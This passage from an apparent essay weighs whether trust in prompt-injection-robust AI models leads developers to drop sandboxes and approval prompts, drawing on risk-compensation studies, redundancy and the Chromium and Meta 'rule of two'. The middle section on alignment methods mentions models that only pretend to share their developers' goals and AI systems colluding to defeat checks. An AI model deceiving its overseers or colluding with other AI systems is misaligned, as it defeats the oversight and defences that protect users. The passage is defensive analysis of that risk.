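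The 55% is easy to misread as an offset of 55%. It measures exposure to the edge, and the effect on injuries depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose that falls rise in proportion to exposure, and that the protection prevents a fixed share of the injuries that would otherwise follow:

| Share of injuries the protection prevents | Expected change in injuries | Change with 55% more exposure | Offset |
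|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −90% | −84.5% | 6% |
| 50% | −50% | −22.5% | 55% |
| 20% | −20% | +24% | 220% |

A good guardrail loses very little of its benefit when exposure rises by 55%. The same increase does net harm only if the protection prevents less than about 35% of injuries. The experiment could not show which case applies to real roofers, because the participants stood on a laboratory floor and could not fall off it. Mohammadhasanzadeh says the results don't necessarily mean the safety measures are ineffective.

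The students knew they were safe at every level, so they might act more cautiously or more boldly near a real edge. A roofer has a much stronger reason to stay back, but also works for months without falling and might grow bolder than a student does in a single session.

The guardrail produced the strongest response. The dissertation classes it as a measure that prevents injuries, while the harness only makes them less serious. A stronger response to prevention matches the road evidence on brakes and airbags. However, the students with the guardrail also wore the harness, so they may have been responding to a second protection of any kind. The researchers would have needed a group with a guardrail and no harness to separate the two explanations.

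### Working against the clock

*Productivity-Safety Model*, a second paper from the roofing project, tested the belief of many safety managers that a safer site is also more productive because workers who don't have to worry about hazards can concentrate on the job. It concluded that this belief leaves out compensation. Protection lowered the students' sense of danger, and the wish to get more done then pushed them toward more risk. This pattern is close to Peltzman's account of the driver in a hurry, and it fits a developer whose manager counts finished features.

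In a later experiment, Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022), *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers' decision dynamics under time pressure*, had 33 students move live power lines from an old pole to a new one in a simulator. The students wore real insulating gloves and a fall-arrest system. If they came too close to a line, they saw and heard an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge. They first worked at their own pace. In one later round they had ten seconds less than they had first needed, and in another they had the same deadline and took a memory test while they worked. They could earn extra pay for meeting the targets.

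The line workers' performance fell by 13% under the deadline. *Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors*, by Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues, reports a 42% drop with the memory test added. Both papers interpret this as people relying too much on their protective gear.

The design can't support that interpretation. Everyone had the same gear in every round, and nobody faced the deadline without that gear, so haste alone could explain the mistakes. The scoring also exaggerates the loss of safety. Missed deadlines counted as errors, although the first round had no deadline, and so did mistakes in the memory test, so scores could have fallen even if the number of arc flashes didn't rise.

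Pooladvand and colleagues also inferred that the students had a false sense of security, partly because their heart rates did not rise significantly under pressure. But when asked, the students described the rushed rounds as high-risk. It seems more likely that they knew the danger and hurried anyway, or had too much to do at once.

### Asking the workers

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Compensation in Construction Workers' Activities*, observed a building site in Sydney and listed 15 situations in which protection might encourage risk. They gave a questionnaire to all 95 construction workers there, and 63 replied. Respondents rated how much more or less likely they were to do things such as overreach from a ladder while wearing proper equipment. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change, the average for each situation was between 3.60 and 3.87.

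These averages are well above 3, but they are weak evidence of how much risk anyone took. "Somewhat more likely" could mean one extra overreach a week or one a year. The researchers also chose the situations because they already suspected compensation in them. The 15 averages are so close together that some workers may have treated each situation as the same general question about whether equipment makes people bolder.

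Workers with at least ten years' experience scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on compensation than the others, and those who had never been injured at work scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than those who had. The injury result is the opposite of what one might expect if compensation were causing many injuries. Feng and colleagues suggest that workers become more cautious after an injury, which is plausible, though those with the worst injuries may also have left the trade and so missed the survey.

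A later survey of 88 roof tilers in New South Wales, *Risk-compensation behaviors on construction sites* (2017), linked risk compensation to overconfidence and to a belief in one's own control over safety. Experienced developers who have never had an agent hijacked would seem prone to both, and few developers have had this happen.

In three interviews on the Sydney site, workers said protective equipment raised their confidence, but they also named money, time and pressure from managers. One example was a painter who rushes to finish from a scaffold so that nobody has to set it up again the next day. Workers complained that the equipment was too tight or fell off. A worker who takes off a helmet because it hurts may not feel any safer than before.

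### What the loggers' boots stopped

In *The additional physical strain caused by safety equipment in logging work*, Klen and Louhevaara (1978) had people walk on a treadmill in safety clothing, boots, a tool belt and protectors, which could weigh about 3 kg more than normal work clothes. The equipment raised physical strain, judged by heart rate, by 3% to 11%. Loggers who carry this all day have a reason other than trust to leave some of it behind. In a survey from the early 1980s, 88% of loggers always wore a helmet but only 32% always wore eye protection, partly because of its design.

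*The protective influence of logger's safety equipment* (1983) used a postal survey with a sample of 1,200 loggers. Among those who used power saws, 27% reported at least one incident in the past year in which the equipment had prevented an injury. They estimated that each such injury would have kept them off work for an average of 15 days. The equipment therefore saved an estimated average of at least four working days a year per saw operator, which seems well worth some extra strain.

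This calculation assumes that the same incidents would have happened without the equipment. A logger in padded trousers might let the saw come closer to his leg, and the calculation would then credit the padding with stopping an accident it had helped to cause. Likewise, if a developer gives an agent riskier work because a sandbox is there, the number of forbidden connections the sandbox blocks will overstate how much protection it adds. But the equipment would have to cause a great many of these incidents before it did net harm, because it prevented injury in all of them.

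Injury records also suggest that protective equipment reduces injuries. *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that equipment such as helmets, gloves and goggles was associated with substantially fewer injuries across several industries. The review warns that well-run workplaces are more likely both to provide equipment and to control hazards in other ways, so the equipment's apparent benefit may be due to good management. Even so, such a consistent advantage would be surprising if workers usually offset the whole benefit.

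### Watching for rare failures

People compensate to gain time, comfort or money, but those who supervise a reliable machine can also become less safe without choosing to do anything differently. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to monitor the automation. Even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The person also loses skill through lack of practice, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

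Later researchers called this automation complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less well than they should because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers carry out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and asked them to step in when it missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had little trouble catching failures when monitoring the engine was their only task.

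Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. In some of the studies, people caught a smaller share of failures when failures were rarer, as expected from Bainbridge's argument. Attention declined similarly in the partial driving automation trials as drivers got used to a system that worked.

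A roofer who leans over a guardrail to finish faster knowingly accepts a risk to save time, while a supervisor who misses a failure may sincerely believe they were watching. Raising the penalty for an accident should make the roofer step back, but it won't do much for a supervisor whose attention has drifted after two hours of correct results. This distinction is not completely sharp. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a person with several jobs should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Some of what looks like complacency is therefore a sensible use of limited attention, and it becomes a mistake only when the person checks less than the remaining risk justifies.

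Developers do this kind of watching when they review approval prompts. A more robust model makes dangerous requests rarer, so a developer may become worse at spotting them, even if the prompts stay on and the developer never hears about the model's robustness. If a new model halves the number of dangerous requests, a reviewer cancels the whole gain only by missing twice as large a share of them. A careful reviewer who missed 30% could come to miss 60%, but one who already missed 90% can't do twice as badly, so at least some of the model's improvement will survive. A network limit doesn't have this problem, since it blocks a forbidden connection just as reliably after a year without one.

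### The cap and the high shelf

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs to keep small children from opening the bottles. The economist Kip Viscusi studied the results in *The Lulling Effect* and saw two ways the caps could fail. Parents might leave them off because they were hard to open, or might put the bottles where children could reach them because the caps were supposedly "child proof". A parent who moves the aspirin from a high shelf to the bedside table has dropped an outer defense because the product itself seems safer. This is the closest case in this literature to a developer who removes a sandbox after upgrading to a more robust model.

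Viscusi found that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. He also found that the trend in children swallowing pain relievers had shifted upward since 1972, which he called alarming. He attributed this to the caps making parents less careful with medicines in general, including those without the caps. He named this the lulling effect.

Products without safety caps matter so much because any increase in the number of children who reach them means more poisonings. By contrast, if a closed safety cap stops 80% of the children who get hold of a bottle, poisonings will rise only if more than five times as many children get hold of one, which is hard to believe. If parents leave the cap off 40% of these bottles, the caps stop only 48% of the children, and poisonings will rise if slightly less than twice as many children reach the medicine. Parents could therefore lose little of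 the caps' benefit on aspirin and still cause net harm through the other bottles they leave on the table.

Viscusi's evidence for a general decline in caution is less direct than his evidence on aspirin. If families bought more of the other pain relievers during the 1970s, more children would have swallowed them even if parents were as careful as before. His argument depends on how well his analysis separated the effect of rising sales from that of carelessness. Like Peltzman's, it also depends on a projection of what would have happened without the rule.

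Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, looked at deaths instead. He calculated the annual rates at which children under five died after accidentally swallowing oral prescription drugs from 1964 to 1992, and used a regression to estimate how the packaging changed those rates from 1974 onward. He concluded that the packaging had reduced deaths. According to Trauma Survivors Network's *Child Resistant Packaging*, it contributed to a 45% reduction in child poisoning deaths over those years.

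Child deaths were likely to fall for other reasons too. Viscusi (2005), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, argues that a society becomes safer as it grows richer, whatever its regulators do. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, an alert from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, staff report that death rates from aspirin and prescription medicines declined even after they allowed for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of the products people used. They estimated that the caps had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The agency has an interest in showing that safety rules work, but its adjustments address the most obvious alternative explanation.

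The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they counted different things. Viscusi studied aspirin and other pain relievers, and counted each poisoning equally, whether the child swallowed two tablets or thirty. Rodgers studied prescription drugs and counted only deaths. A stiff cap could slow a child down enough for a parent to arrive before the child swallows many tablets, so deaths might fall even if the number of poisonings barely changed.

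A fall in deaths doesn't disprove the lulling effect either. If engineers had expected the caps to prevent 60% of deaths and they prevented 45%, 25% of the expected benefit would have been offset. Neither study measured where parents kept their medicine before and after 1972, which would be the most useful thing to know. The death figures are good evidence that caps did more good than harm for the drugs that had them. Whether parents became careless with other bottles is much less certain, and the total effect on children depends on both.

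Children still get into medicine despite child-resistant caps. Worst Pills, Best Pills reports a survey of 4,496 callers whose young children had got hold of pills without an adult's knowledge. In 34% of cases the pills were prescription products, nearly all of which must come in child-resistant packaging. We can't tell from this whether caps made the parents careless, because some would have left pills lying around anyway. But it does show that parents still need to keep capped medicine out of reach. Safe Kids Worldwide (2020), a child safety organization, tells parents that child-resistant packaging is not child-proof. Similarly, a model with a low attack success rate is not immune to attack.

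### From households to firms

Viscusi describes two ways that safety caps can fail, and only one has a close parallel in a robust model. The other is that parents leave the cap off, and a developer can't do the same with a model's training. Leaving off a stiff cap is more like turning off an awkward sandbox. Because caps can fail in both ways, they may have lost more of their benefit than robustness will.

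Carelessness could also spread between a firm's products. Suppose a company loosens its standard settings because its best model is very hard to fool, then applies them to a cheaper model that reads customer emails overnight. Like the bottle without a cap, the cheaper model lacks the protection that led people to relax. The company could then have more incidents overall even if its main agent became safer.

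A roofer who leans too far will probably be the one who gets hurt, but a parent who leaves out the aspirin endangers a child. Most parents would do almost anything to keep their children safe, so if they became less careful after 1972, they must have misjudged the risk. A firm can make the same mistake about an AI model, and it usually cares less about its customers than parents do about their children. The household evidence may therefore understate how readily firms will drop a defense that protects other people.

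Employers pay for some of the harm to their own workers. The economists Ruser and Butler list higher wages for dangerous jobs, insurance premiums, government fines and the disruption that follows an injury. These costs give a construction company a reason to keep the guardrail even if its roofers would rather work without one. Customers whose data an agent can reach have much less influence. They don't get a discount for the added danger the way workers get higher wages, and they usually can't find out that a firm has turned off its sandbox.

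A firm's security team can compare a new model's test results with what the sandbox blocks, whereas most parents could not evaluate an aspirin bottle in a similar way. But the team often decides for the whole firm, so its mistakes affect far more people than one parent's would.

Injured workers on the Sydney site reported taking fewer risks than their colleagues. A developer who removes a sandbox may never learn caution this way, because any data stolen as a result belong to someone else, and the developer may be working on another project by the time anyone traces the theft.

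## What layered defense has taught security and nuclear engineers

When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they had three ways to stop it. Electrically controlled rods could slide in automatically. If those failed, a physicist with an axe would cut a rope to drop another rod, and if that failed, three men would pour a cadmium solution over the reactor. An electrical fault that disabled the automatic rods would not have stopped the physicist from cutting the rope.

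Later power reactors kept their fuel inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside a containment building. By the 1990s, international nuclear guidance set out five levels of defense in depth, from preventing faults to protecting the public after a release of radiation. But having many layers doesn't guarantee that they work independently. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation. Cables for several safety systems ran through the same area, and the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling.

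Around 2000 the US National Security Agency promoted defense in depth for computer networks, where the layers include firewalls, access controls and monitoring. Layered defense is harder there because attackers, unlike accidents, can look for a single weakness that defeats several layers at once. Bunn (2004) notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that security has to withstand intelligent people, who may think of an attack the designers missed.

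How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the two extremes. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten will fail 10% of the time, the same as a single layer.

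### Programs that failed together

Spare parts often fail independently because they wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed getting around this with N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, both will fail on only one input in a million.

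*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference version.

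Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. That is about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at the two universities still made the same mistakes. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways this can happen. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

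The published failure counts show how much the choice of backup matters. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million tests. These are three of the programs that could have backed it up:

| Backup | Backup's own failures | Version 8's failures that the backup shared |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 |

Version 20 was right 99.9% of the time, but it would have been useless as a backup for version 8 because it failed every time version 8 did. Version 22, the least reliable program in the experiment, gave the correct answer on 89% of the inputs where version 8 failed. Someone choosing a backup by overall reliability would have preferred version 20 to version 22.

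Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result may not hold for other problems. They concluded only that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies.

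Testing can't easily support the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it for software that must almost never fail. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would require running them for about three billion hours without a joint failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine.

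Engineers can also design a system to stay safe when its program versions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed, so nobody had to work out which one was right. A train was in danger only if both programs made the same mistake, although the experiment suggests that this happens more often than one would hope.

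The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again, because language models have made them easy to write. Two versions from the same model could easily have more in common than two students' programs did, and so could a coding agent and a classifier that share a model. A crude limit on network traffic may be a better backup, as version 22 was among the students' programs.

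### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

A vendor can train a model with several methods and describe the result as layered. Dung and Mai asked whether such layers would fail together. They judged each of seven methods for aligning AI systems, or making them behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might defeat it. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and training that generalizes badly to new situations.

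Three of the methods are relatively cheap and fit into companies' existing training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The second method uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge human feedback to be vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. They judge the other two methods to be vulnerable to the same five, and also to AI systems colluding with each other. Combining all three would therefore add little protection where human feedback fails.

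Other pairs overlap less. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and it doesn't depend on a second AI system that could collude. Dung and Mai think the two methods together would cover almost all seven conditions, if developers can combine them. Bad generalization remains a problem because it threatens every method they studied except one that avoids building an AI agent.

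These judgments come from reasoning about each method, and nobody observed the methods failing together. The paper's table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Two methods can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. The analysis is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't show how likely a joint failure is.

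Dung and Mai considered only methods that make the model itself safer, not monitoring or other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model. They call those controls promising additions because they differ so much from the methods considered. They also recommend that researchers often favor a method that fails differently from the rest, even if it fails more often. That is a good argument for keeping a sandbox as models improve.

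### How extra layers can backfire

Adding layers can also reduce safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure through common-cause error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Common-cause error means that an added part creates a new way for everything to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's illustration, an airplane on which 40% of engine failures, for example those that start a fire, destroy all the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a very long series of flights, and the airplane can fly on one:

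| Engines | Chance of losing the airplane |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% |
| 3 | 1.20% |
| 4 | 1.59% |

Adding a second engine to an airplane makes it slightly safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than it was with one, because each engine adds another possible fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. Security software can also introduce new failures. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

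Social shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to make up for it. Spare engines don't know about each other, but guards do. In Sagan's model a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, showed how much this depends on the assumption. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value, the force as a whole does far better:

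| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are worthless, which is hard to reconcile with the sites that employ more than six. Bunn also thought that more guards could make each one braver. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were so outnumbered. He noted that no public data showed how strong these effects were, and suggested measuring them in mock attacks.

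George Apostolakis went further in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), where he judged that Sagan's kind of redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for common-cause error and shirking, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, so this result is weak evidence about how often real guards overcompensate.

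Sagan calls risk compensation that goes too far "overcompensation," and his main example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, worried that cold weather would stop a rubber O-ring from sealing a joint. Four senior managers at the company initially supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring backed up the first. The cold stiffened both rings, and all seven people on board died.

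To explain the decision, the official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that had gradually come to accept risky operations as normal. Both explanations are compatible with Sagan's, and he has unusually direct evidence. One of the managers later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right about the first ring, and the answer was that the second would seal. The backup was therefore one of the managers' reasons for going ahead, though nobody can know whether they would have postponed the launch without it.

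NASA accepted a more dangerous launch that night, without removing a layer, because it thought it had two layers when for this purpose it had one. A developer can make the same mistake by giving an agent access to payment systems because the firm has both a robust model and a filter, without checking whether one attack could get past both.

### Lapses that nobody notices

Layers of defense can decay even if nobody trusts them too much. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In a system with several defenses, a lapse in one has no immediate, visible effect because the others still hold. Skipping that defense saves time or money immediately, so people under pressure to cut costs keep moving closer to the limit of what is safe. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's work sets off an accident.

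Rasmussen's main case is the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traces the disaster to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking that several departments and companies made separately. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see how much the others had already reduced the ship's safety. He makes a similar argument about Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. At the time, the plant's refrigeration system was switched off and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service.

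Unnoticed lapses can double the expected damage from attacks, even when nobody has decided to drop a defense. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the attacks that get past a model, and each month there is a 2% chance that someone accidentally disables it. If the firm checks the filter only once a year, it will be off about 11% of the time on average, and about 20% of those attacks will get through instead of 10%. With monthly checks, about 11% would get through.

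A more robust model makes such lapses harder to notice, because fewer attacks reach the filter. A month with no blocked attacks would look suspicious if ten usually reached the filter, but if only one did each year, the filter could be off for months before anyone noticed. An observer might later blame the missing filter on trust in the model, when in fact nobody knew it was off.

Rasmussen also expected people to compensate for a wider safety margin by using it up, much as drivers do with anti-lock brakes. He thought safety campaigns would work only as long as managers kept up the pressure, and that the most promising remedy was to show people where the limit is and let them practice working near it. For agents, this could mean letting developers watch planted attacks reach the sandbox and see what it blocks.

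### Trust in one strong layer

Computer security has several famous examples of a strong layer with little behind it. People often cite them as warnings about complacency, but the records rarely show that anyone removed a defense because they trusted another.

Company networks are the most familiar case. In 1990 William Cheswick, who worked on AT&T's connection to the internet, described the company's network as having "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A gateway inspected traffic from outside, while the machines inside largely trusted one another. In 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into the network of the American retailer Target, reached its payment terminals and stole about 40 million card numbers.

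In the Target case, weak internal defenses turned one stolen password into a huge theft, but the case doesn't show that Target had let stronger defenses lapse. Early supporters of firewalls argued for them because firms had too many badly secured machines to fix one by one, so in many firms the weak defenses predated the firewall. The firewall may then have made managers less willing to pay for repairs. That would be a form of risk compensation, but proving it would require budgets or memos from before and after the firewall was installed.

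Java applets are a closer parallel to robust models, because their protection was built into Java itself. Applets were small programs that web pages sent to a visitor's browser from 1995 onward. Java checked their code to prevent it from misusing memory, and a security manager refused requests such as reading the user's files. Researchers at Princeton found ways around these protections within about a year. By January 2013, attacks were so serious that the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

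Here too, the strong layer failed. But browsers in 1995 had no operating-system sandbox that Java could have replaced, so nobody dropped one. When Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a sandbox around web pages, it let plug-ins such as Java run outside it. Chrome's engineers said they did this for compatibility, because existing plug-ins relied on full access to the computer. An outsider could easily have mistaken the decision for confidence in Java.

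In late 2001 Oracle began to advertise its database software as "Unbreakable". Within months the British researcher David Litchfield published a long list of flaws in Oracle's products, some of which let an attacker take control of a server. Oracle's security chief defended the slogan by citing the independent evaluations the software had passed.

This episode is good evidence against trusting a vendor's slogan, but almost no evidence about whether slogans make customers careless. The well-known accounts cover only the advertisements, the flaws and the repairs. They don't establish whether customers removed firewalls or delayed updates because of the slogan.

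### When Chrome can leave out a sandbox

Google's Chrome browser is a better-documented case, and it goes the other way. Its engineers deliberately let built-in safety replace an outer layer, under a written rule. The rule belongs to Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, and dates from 2019, according to Willison, in *Chromium Docs*. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of these properties:

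- input from an untrustworthy source, such as a web page
- an unsafe programming language
- high privilege, meaning broad access to the user's computer

In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that the program should not touch. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent this kind of mistake. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines untrusted input, an unsafe language, and high privilege. A programmer who wants to process images from strangers in C++ must therefore put the code in a sandbox, which lowers its privilege. The same code written in Rust can run without the sandbox.

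The Chromium project had good evidence that memory mistakes were the main danger. In March 2019, only about 5 of its 130 public critical-severity bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. If Rust prevented all the bugs that were, and added no new ones, critical bugs would become 26 times rarer. By the break-even rule, dropping a sandbox would then do net harm only if the sandbox stopped more than about 96% of attacks. This calculation treats every bug as equally useful to an attacker. The advantage is smaller for the broader group of serious bugs. Chromium's *Memory safety* attributes about 70% of 912 such bugs to memory mistakes, which lowers the break-even point to about 70%.

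The motive was partly convenience, as it often is for developers who use agents. Starting a separate sandboxed process takes time and memory. Google says in *How we're making Chrome and the web safer in the AI Era* that Rust lets it run complex features at high privilege "without the performance penalties of sandboxing". In late 2025, Chrome Security reported that it had replaced several C++ components, which had read data in separate processes, with memory-safe ones. Another change simply added protection, because a Rust program for reading JSON, a common data format, replaced C++ code that had sometimes run at high privilege with no sandbox.

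Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections of code. Chromium accepts these sections only if they are small, documented, reviewed by an expert and reachable only through a safe interface. Some Android functions look like Java but pass the work to C++, so Chromium does not count them as memory-safe. Developers who use AI models could benefit from similarly checking which model handles each request, because a product named after a robust model may send some requests to an older one.

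The rule also covers only one decision. Chromium still sandboxes the code that displays web pages, and Chromium's *Security rules* tell programmers to assume that an attacker already controls that code. Old violations of the rule remain. On Windows, the C++ code that handles network traffic still runs without a sandbox by default, although the team is working to change that.

Rust code can still fail. Averlon's *CVE-2026-87528* describes a flaw, listed under Rust in Chrome for Windows, that could let a malicious web page run code outside the sandbox. A standard scoring system rated it 9.6 out of 10, though Chromium rated it only medium. The flaw shows what Chrome gives up by running high-privilege Rust code without a sandbox to limit the damage, but it doesn't make the rule a mistake, because C++ code had many more such flaws. Google hasn't published a comparison of successful attacks before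 and after each replacement, so the overall effect on risk is unknown. But the engineers compared the defenses against a specific threat before choosing one, so this is substitution rather than compensation.

### Meta's version for AI agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) adapts the idea for AI agents. It says that an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

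Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. It has all three properties, so the developer must restrict one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or wait for the user to approve each message before sending it.

A coding agent also has all three properties if it reads web pages, runs on a laptop with cloud keys, and can send data anywhere. Hiding the keys or blocking all outgoing data would make it comply with the rule. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. In one of Meta's examples, an agent starts with internet access, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

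| | Chromium | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Bugs in code that reads hostile data | Hostile instructions that an agent follows |
| If all three properties are present | The security team generally refuses the code | Someone or something reliable must supervise |
| Can built-in safety replace an outer defense? | Yes, if the code is memory-safe | Not yet, however robust the model |

The last row shows the most important difference. "Unsafe language" is one of Chromium's three properties, so a programmer can satisfy the rule by using a safer language. Meta's list has no equivalent, such as "easily fooled model", so upgrading to a better model doesn't let a developer drop any defenses. Meta says the rule applies until research allows models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, so robustness could eventually count.

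Rust's rules exclude a whole class of memory errors for every possible input, apart from errors in sections marked unsafe or in Rust itself. A programmer can also check which language a component uses. An AI model's attack success rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks that somebody tried. No test so far gives developers the kind of guarantee that would let a robust model replace the sandbox under a rule like Chromium's.

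Meta's rule has weaknesses. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without access to private data, for example by publishing malicious code in a public project. Supervision can also be weak if people accept approval prompts without reading them, a risk Meta acknowledges. Meta tells developers to use the rule alongside other defenses. It also expects that the rule will not fit some popular uses, such as background agents, where asking a person for approval is disruptive.

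Chrome's teams treat the two kinds of safety differently. In early 2026, Chrome Security reported using more Rust in the browser's high-privilege process. In the same summary, the team behind Chrome's AI agent, which can browse websites for the user, said it was building on the agent's layered defenses and collecting more attacks to test them.

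## Whether developers drop outer defenses when they trust the model

Few firms publish a rule like Chromium's for their AI agents, so most evidence on how developers set up agents comes from usage logs, surveys, vendors' guidance and accounts of accidents. This evidence shows that many developers run agents with few checks, and that people often watch an agent less once they trust it. It's far less clear that trust is why the checks are missing. Nobody appears to have tested whether a vendor's claim about built-in robustness changes which defenses developers keep.

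### How often the checks are off

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that turns off every approval prompt, according to Anthropic. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

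Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. A rule that permits every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule like the `python` one, but the wording is unclear about whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users wrote one that broad.

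These figures show that developers skip approval prompts, but not why they do or whether they use a sandbox. The 25% includes both developers who skip every prompt inside a locked-down sandbox, which gives up fairly little protection, and those who do so on a laptop with cloud keys, which gives up a great deal.

Firms that build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem more careful. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled almost a million agent actions and found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% (about 8,000) looked irreversible. Claude made these judgments from single requests, without seeing how the customer had set up the agent. An agent with one safeguard may still lack the one that would stop a particular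 attack.

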